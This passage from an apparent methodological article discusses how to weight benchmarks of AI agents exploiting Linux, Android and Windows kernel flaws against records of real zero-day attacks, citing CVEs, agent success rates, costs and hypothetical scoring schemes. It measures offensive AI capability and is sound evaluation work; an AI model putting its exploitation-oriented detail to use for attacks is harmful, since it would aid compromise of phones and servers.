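The comparison doesn't extend to servers because no confirmed server zero-day is available. CISA's Linux entries look somewhat more like kernelCTF. At least three of the flaws CISA added in 2026 are in networking code, including one that The Hacker News describes as an out-of-bounds write. These are n-days or undated cases. kernelCTF may therefore be a reasonable source of tasks about attacks on servers with public flaws, but a poor source of tasks about phones.

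Google's rules also shape the archive. In a year when io_uring made up 60% of submissions, Google also found it in every submission that got past its experimental defences. In the later collection that Pu and colleagues sorted, at most 9 of the 100 bugs can be in io_uring, because the other 91 belong to named groups that don't include it. Even if all 16 bugs they had to drop were in io_uring, its share would be no more than 22%.

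Google made a similar change when it removed nftables, part of the packet-filtering code, from the long-term-support target. *Clash, Burn, and Exploit*, a conference talk abstract on InfoconDB, describes how a team hurried to finish an nftables exploit just before the removal. The speakers call it the last nftables exploit on that target.

A builder who keeps kernelCTF's mix is also partly weighting the benchmark by what Google chose to reward. One edition of its rules paid 21,000 dollars for an exploit against Google's container operating system, but half as much if the exploit used io_uring or user namespaces, a feature that lets ordinary users reach more of the kernel. On the long-term-support target, Google added 20,000 dollars for exploits that worked without user namespaces.

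The mix of bug classes can change a score considerably. The stronger model that Pu and colleagues tested triggered 14 of the 16 out-of-bounds bugs but only 42 of the 82 use-after-free and double-free bugs, for an overall score of 57%. The phone cases include three from each group, and weighting the groups equally raises the score to 69%.

Components mattered much less. The same model's success rate ranged from 53% on packet filtering to 67% on the small "others" group, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Race conditions mattered more, as the model triggered 7 of the 24 bugs that involved one and 49 of the 76 that didn't. For Linux tasks, it may therefore be more useful to define strata by bug class and whether the bug involves a race than by component. These figures cover only triggering a bug, and the pattern could differ for complete exploits.

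### Flaws that appear on both lists

CVE-2024-1086, a use-after-free in the packet-filtering code, is probably the best-known flaw that links kernelCTF to real attacks. Its finder built an exploit for kernelCTF's hardened target and published it in March 2024. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue about two months later.

This shows that kernelCTF bugs can be useful to attackers. But Google pays researchers only after they publish their exploits, so attackers who first used a flaw after publication may have copied the exploit. In that case, kernelCTF itself would have contributed to the overlap. A builder should compare the publication date with the date of the first known attack, and leave the question open if CISA's evidence is unpublished.

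Matching the rest of the catalogue is simple in principle, because Google's public spreadsheet of kernelCTF submissions lists CVE identifiers. The 2026 additions to check include Copy Fail, Fragnesia, the old container escape, the IPv6 flaw and the three flaws from September. None of these seven is among the 20 Linux flaws in KEX-bench.

The result should give two percentages: the share of the benchmark's bugs known to have been exploited, and the share of known exploited flaws that the benchmark covers. If three of kernelCTF's 116 bugs matched a catalogue with 25 Linux entries, attackers would be known to have used under 3% of the archive, and the archive would cover 12% of the known exploited flaws. Reporting only that "three kernelCTF bugs were exploited in real attacks" would accurately show that the archive is relevant but omit how little the two lists overlap.

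A representative collection needs roughly the right share of each kind of case, and matching individual flaws can't establish that. Even containing all of CISA's Linux entries wouldn't make kernelCTF representative, because it could still have no GPU driver flaws.

The Windows half of KEX-bench has a clearer connection to zero-day attacks. At least two of its 20 flaws, CVE-2021-40449 and CVE-2022-21882, are Win32k zero-days that Stone discusses in her review of 2021. For each task, Jang and colleagues needed a vulnerable kernel they could reproduce, a specific effect for the agent to achieve, and a checker that could distinguish that effect from a crash. They don't list past exploitation as a requirement.

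### How AI benchmarks chose their kernel tasks

The four recent studies in this table all use real vulnerabilities, but they selected them for different purposes.

| Study | Kernel tasks | How the researchers chose them | What they set out to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | 100 Linux | kernelCTF bugs with an upstream fix and a kernel that would start | Whether agents can trigger known exploitable bugs |
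| Wang and colleagues | 193 Linux, out of 898 tasks | kernelCTF bugs and severe memory or timing bugs from syzbot | Whether agents can turn a triggering input into a full exploit |
| Jang and colleagues | 25 Linux and 20 Windows | Flaws from public databases, vendor advisories and Google's exploit repository | Whether agents can achieve a precise effect on the kernel |
| Shehada and Qian | 38 Linux flaws triggered on Android, from 152 candidates | Public Linux fixes from 33 months, filtered for relevance to Android | Whether agents can exploit Android phones that lack a public fix |

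None of them presents its mix of tasks as a sample of real attacks. Wang and colleagues call ExploitGym realistic because its vulnerabilities affected widely used software, but that claim is about the individual tasks. Readers are most likely to err by treating the overall percentage as a success rate against real targets.

ExploitGym's 193 kernel tasks come from kernelCTF and syzbot. Every kernelCTF bug has a working exploit, but nobody has shown that every syzbot bug can be exploited, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible. GPT-5.5 solved 22 tasks, which is 11% of the kernel tasks but could be a larger share of the solvable ones. In ExploitGym's browser tasks, agents did better on bugs reported by people than on bugs found by an automated system. If the same holds for kernels, the score also depends on how many tasks came from each source, which the paper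 doesn't report.

Shehada and Qian's test most closely resembles the phone attacks. They began with fixes in upstream Linux and removed those in code that an Android app could not reach. Without a ready-made example, an AI agent then had to trigger each remaining bug from an ordinary app on a virtual phone and develop the crash or memory error into full control. A separate evaluator tested the finished app on a freshly started phone with Android's normal defences switched on.

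The agents triggered 38 of the 152 candidate bugs and built working exploits for 17, which is 11% of all candidates and 45% of the bugs they triggered. The 45% figure is more comparable with results from ExploitGym, which supplies a triggering input, though the defences and targets still differ. Successful attempts took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and cost a median of $321. On Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, 12 of 14 trials succeeded.

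Even this study doesn't cover the drivers that phone attackers are known to favour. It includes only code from the common kernel that Google builds for Android, and manufacturers supply most hardware drivers separately. This excludes nine of the 14 phone cases. Three of the remaining five are the USB flaws that attackers exploited through a physical connection, so at most two could have matched the study's starting point, which is inside an app.

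The study also found a reason why attacks on upstream Linux flaws might be missing from the record. Only three of the 17 exploited flaws appeared in Android's security bulletins during the study period. If attackers had used any of the other 14, the bulletins would have had no entry to label as exploited.

AI developers also report kernel exploits from their own tests. Jang and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, which included a chain that gave an ordinary Linux user full control. OpenAI's October search produced exploits for 68% of the kernel bugs its agents had reproduced. Both results show what a system can do at least sometimes. OpenAI's percentage covers bugs that its agents found in code they selected, so it can't replace a success rate on tasks chosen by someone else.

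### Five ways to weight the same results

In a hypothetical benchmark with three strata, an AI system exploits 20% of the GPU driver flaws, 50% of the Linux flaws that phone apps can reach, and 80% of the flaws on Linux servers. Its overall score depends heavily on how much weight each stratum gets.

| Approach | GPU drivers | Linux flaws reachable from phone apps | Linux servers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
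| Recorded cases | 5 cases | 2 cases | 0 cases | 29% |
| Correction for assumed detection | 5/7 of the phone share | 2/7 of the phone share | 0% to 91% | 29% to 76% |
| Deployed systems or potential harm | 10% | 10% | 80% | 71% |
| Equal weight per stratum | One third | One third | One third | 50% |
| No single score | None | None | None | 20%, 50% and 80% |

The first row uses the Android counts from 2021. It estimates how often the system would succeed on a case drawn at random from that year's record: (5 × 20% + 2 × 50% + 0 × 80%) ÷ 7 = 29%. Its weakness is that it gives the server results no weight, so the score would be 29% whether the system solved every server task or none.

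Correcting for detection estimates how the system would do on all the zero-days attackers used, including those nobody noticed, which is probably what most readers want to know. Because no server cases are on record, the calculation has to start from the upper limit of 3.7 expected cases. If phone cases were up to 20 times as likely as server cases to reach the list, servers could account for up to 91% of the total. The score then lies between 29% and 76%. This approach fails when a builder picks a single detection rate and publishes only the resulting score.

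Weights based on deployed systems or potential harm describe what an attacker could affect in future. A cloud operator might give servers 80% of the weight because one server can hold many customers' data. That could be sensible for planning defences, but it reflects a judgement about harm and should not be labelled a "real-world attack distribution".

Counting devices is also awkward because the strata overlap. An Android phone has both a GPU driver and a Linux kernel, and an attacker needs a working exploit for only one of them. If the attacker has one suitable flaw of each kind and the chances of exploiting them are independent, the chance that at least one exploit works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. This is higher than the success rate for either stratum, so an average of the two would understate the danger to the phone.

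Equal weights show how well the system performs across the kinds of target the builder chose to distinguish. They require no attack data, and anyone can check the calculation. But the builder can change the score by redrawing the strata. For example, splitting servers into three strata, each with an 80% success rate, raises the score from 50% to 62%.

A builder can also report the results separately, so that a phone maker can look at the first two figures and a cloud operator at the third. However, a company deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards may want one threshold, and readers who want a ranking will probably average the figures themselves. If a decision requires one number, the people making it should choose the weights for that decision and publish them with the separate results.

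A second hypothetical system exploits 80% of the GPU driver flaws, 50% of the app-reachable Linux flaws and 20% of the server flaws. With equal weights, it scores 50%, the same as the first system. It scores 71% when weighted by recorded cases and 29% when weighted by harm, the reverse of the first system's scores. The equal-weight scores alone would make the two systems look interchangeable, although the second is much more dangerous to phones and the first to servers.

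ExploitGym's results include a reversal of this kind. Claude Mythos Preview solved more tasks overall than GPT-5.5 (157 to 120) but fewer kernel tasks (12 to 22). Both rankings are valid, and which model leads a weighted score depends on how much the kernel tasks count. GPT-5.5 leads if they have more than about 56% of the total weight, while Claude Mythos Preview leads if they are weighted by their actual share of the tasks, 21%.

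### Reporting each stratum and a range

For the first hypothetical system, the detection correction gave plausible weights that produced scores from 29% to 76%, with the split between GPU drivers and other phone flaws held fixed. Letting the GPU share also vary over its interval of 29% to 96% widens the range of scores to between 21% and 77%. All possible weights give scores between 20% and 80%, so the attack data rule out almost none of the scores the system could receive.

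The result would be much more useful if the success rates were similar. With rates of 45%, 50% and 55%, any set of weights gives a score between 45% and 55%, so a builder could report about 50% without settling how common server attacks are. The range therefore shows whether the choice of weights matters for a particular system.

Deciding which weights are plausible before running the system removes the temptation to drop inconvenient ones. Publishing the result for every task lets readers apply their own weights or regroup the tasks when a new attack becomes known.

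A report should give the count and confidence interval for each success rate. A rate of 20% on GPU drivers could mean 2 successes in 10 tasks, for which the exact 95% interval is 3% to 56%. The smallest category in KEX-bench has four tasks, and Jang and colleagues advise readers to treat rates from such small categories as descriptions of the tasks tested.

Repeated attempts can change the result as much as the weights do. Jang and colleagues ran one combination of agent and model five more times on their 25 Linux tasks, with a worked example for each bug. It solved between 8 and 13 tasks per run, an average of 41%, but solved 21 of the 25 (84%) at least once across the five runs. The 84% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can make five attempts, and the 41% figure is the one to use when comparing single runs.

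Pu and colleagues saw less benefit from repetition. Their stronger model triggered 56 bugs in the first run and 52 in the second, for 63 distinct bugs in total. Retrying the remaining failures added only one more. A report should therefore give the number of attempts and the time or money allowed, because the gain from repetition in either study may not carry over to another benchmark.

### A stratum without tasks

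Weighting cannot fix a missing stratum. Suppose a benchmark has no GPU driver tasks, and a system exploits 50% of the Linux flaws that phone apps can reach. The recorded-case weights give GPU drivers five sevenths of the total. The system's score could then be anywhere from 14%, if it would fail on every GPU driver task, to 86%, if it would succeed on all of them, and the benchmark has no result that could narrow this range.

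Software that ignores missing values would divide by the remaining weight and report 50%. That assumes, without testing, that the system is equally good at exploiting GPU driver flaws and the Linux flaws. A builder makes the same kind of assumption less visibly by placing every phone flaw in one "Android" stratum and filling it with upstream Linux bugs.

The builder can narrow the claim and report a score for "Linux flaws reachable from phone apps", or create the missing tasks. GPU driver tasks will probably need physical phones or an accurate emulator of the graphics chip, so they should cost more than tasks in an ordinary virtual machine. The Pixel trials by Shehada and Qian suggest that automated tests on real phones are feasible, although those trials involved bugs in the common kernel. A few GPU tasks would give only a rough estimate, but that is still better than substituting the result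 from another part of the kernel.

Even a large set of server tasks could differ from the unknown zero-days that attackers used against servers, but it can still measure how well a system exploits the server flaws in the benchmark.

### Attacks without public exploits

The attack record has far better information about vulnerabilities than about exploits. At the 2021 rate of five public exploit samples for 58 zero-days, the 17 kernel cases in the wide count would include one or two samples. For most cases, a benchmark builder may know the component and the type of bug but cannot check how much work the exploit took.

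Stone distinguishes a vulnerability from the method used to exploit it, and explains that researchers without a sample or a detailed account of the exploit can study only the vulnerability. For example, Stone considered CVE-2021-30860, a flaw in Apple's graphics software, a classic integer overflow and nothing special, but the Project Zero researchers who analysed the exploit ranked it among the most technically sophisticated they had ever seen. Sorting cases by bug class would group this exploit with much easier ones.

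Matching the shares of components and bug classes seen in real attacks doesn't make a benchmark as hard as those attacks. Two GPU driver flaws of the same type can differ in how much control they give the attacker, how precise the timing must be, and which defences the attacker must bypass. The exploit samples that become public may also be unrepresentative, since they come from attackers whom investigators caught.

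Benchmarks can measure reliability, which is one part of difficulty. kernelCTF has paid a 10,000-dollar bonus for exploits that work in at least 90% of runs. Shehada and Qian tested their 17 exploits in 170 fresh trials and found a median success rate of 90%. Neither figure measures how reliable real attackers need their exploits to be. A spyware company that wants to stay hidden might reject an exploit that crashes one phone in ten, because a crash could lead an investigator to the flaw, but a criminal attacking thousands of unpatched servers might accept far more failures.

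Builders can't estimate weights for these features from five samples, but they can report results separately for each level of defence, for bugs with and without race conditions, and for tasks with and without a triggering example. Where an attack has a detailed public analysis, they can also check whether the matching task requires a similar amount of work. A check on one case doesn't support a claim about the whole stratum.

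### A reporting checklist

A reviewer can use the following list without rerunning the benchmark. Each warning sign should be visible in the published report or its data.

| Item | What the builder should state | Sign of neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset and date | The source, the date of the copy, and the years it covers | The report gives 58 zero-days for 2021 without mentioning the later total of 69, or joins Project Zero's series to GTIG's as if they were one |
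| Definitions | Which patch ends the zero-day period, and which drivers count as kernel code | Copy Fail appears as a zero-day, or kernelCTF's "0-day" label serves as evidence of an attack |
| Unit | Whether a row is a vulnerability, a chain or a campaign | CVE-2022-22706 and CVE-2021-39793 appear as two flaws, or a count of vulnerabilities becomes a number of "attacks" |
| Counts per stratum | The number of real cases and of benchmark tasks in each group, with intervals | The report gives "71%" without "5 of 7", or gives weight to a group that has no tasks |
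| Detection assumptions | The range of relative detection and disclosure rates, with reasons | Linux servers receive zero weight because the record has no confirmed case, and the text says that attackers avoid them |
| Range of scores | Results for each stratum, the weights considered plausible, when the builder chose them, and the lowest and highest scores | The report gives one score to a decimal place, or a ranking that reverses under another reasonable set of weights |
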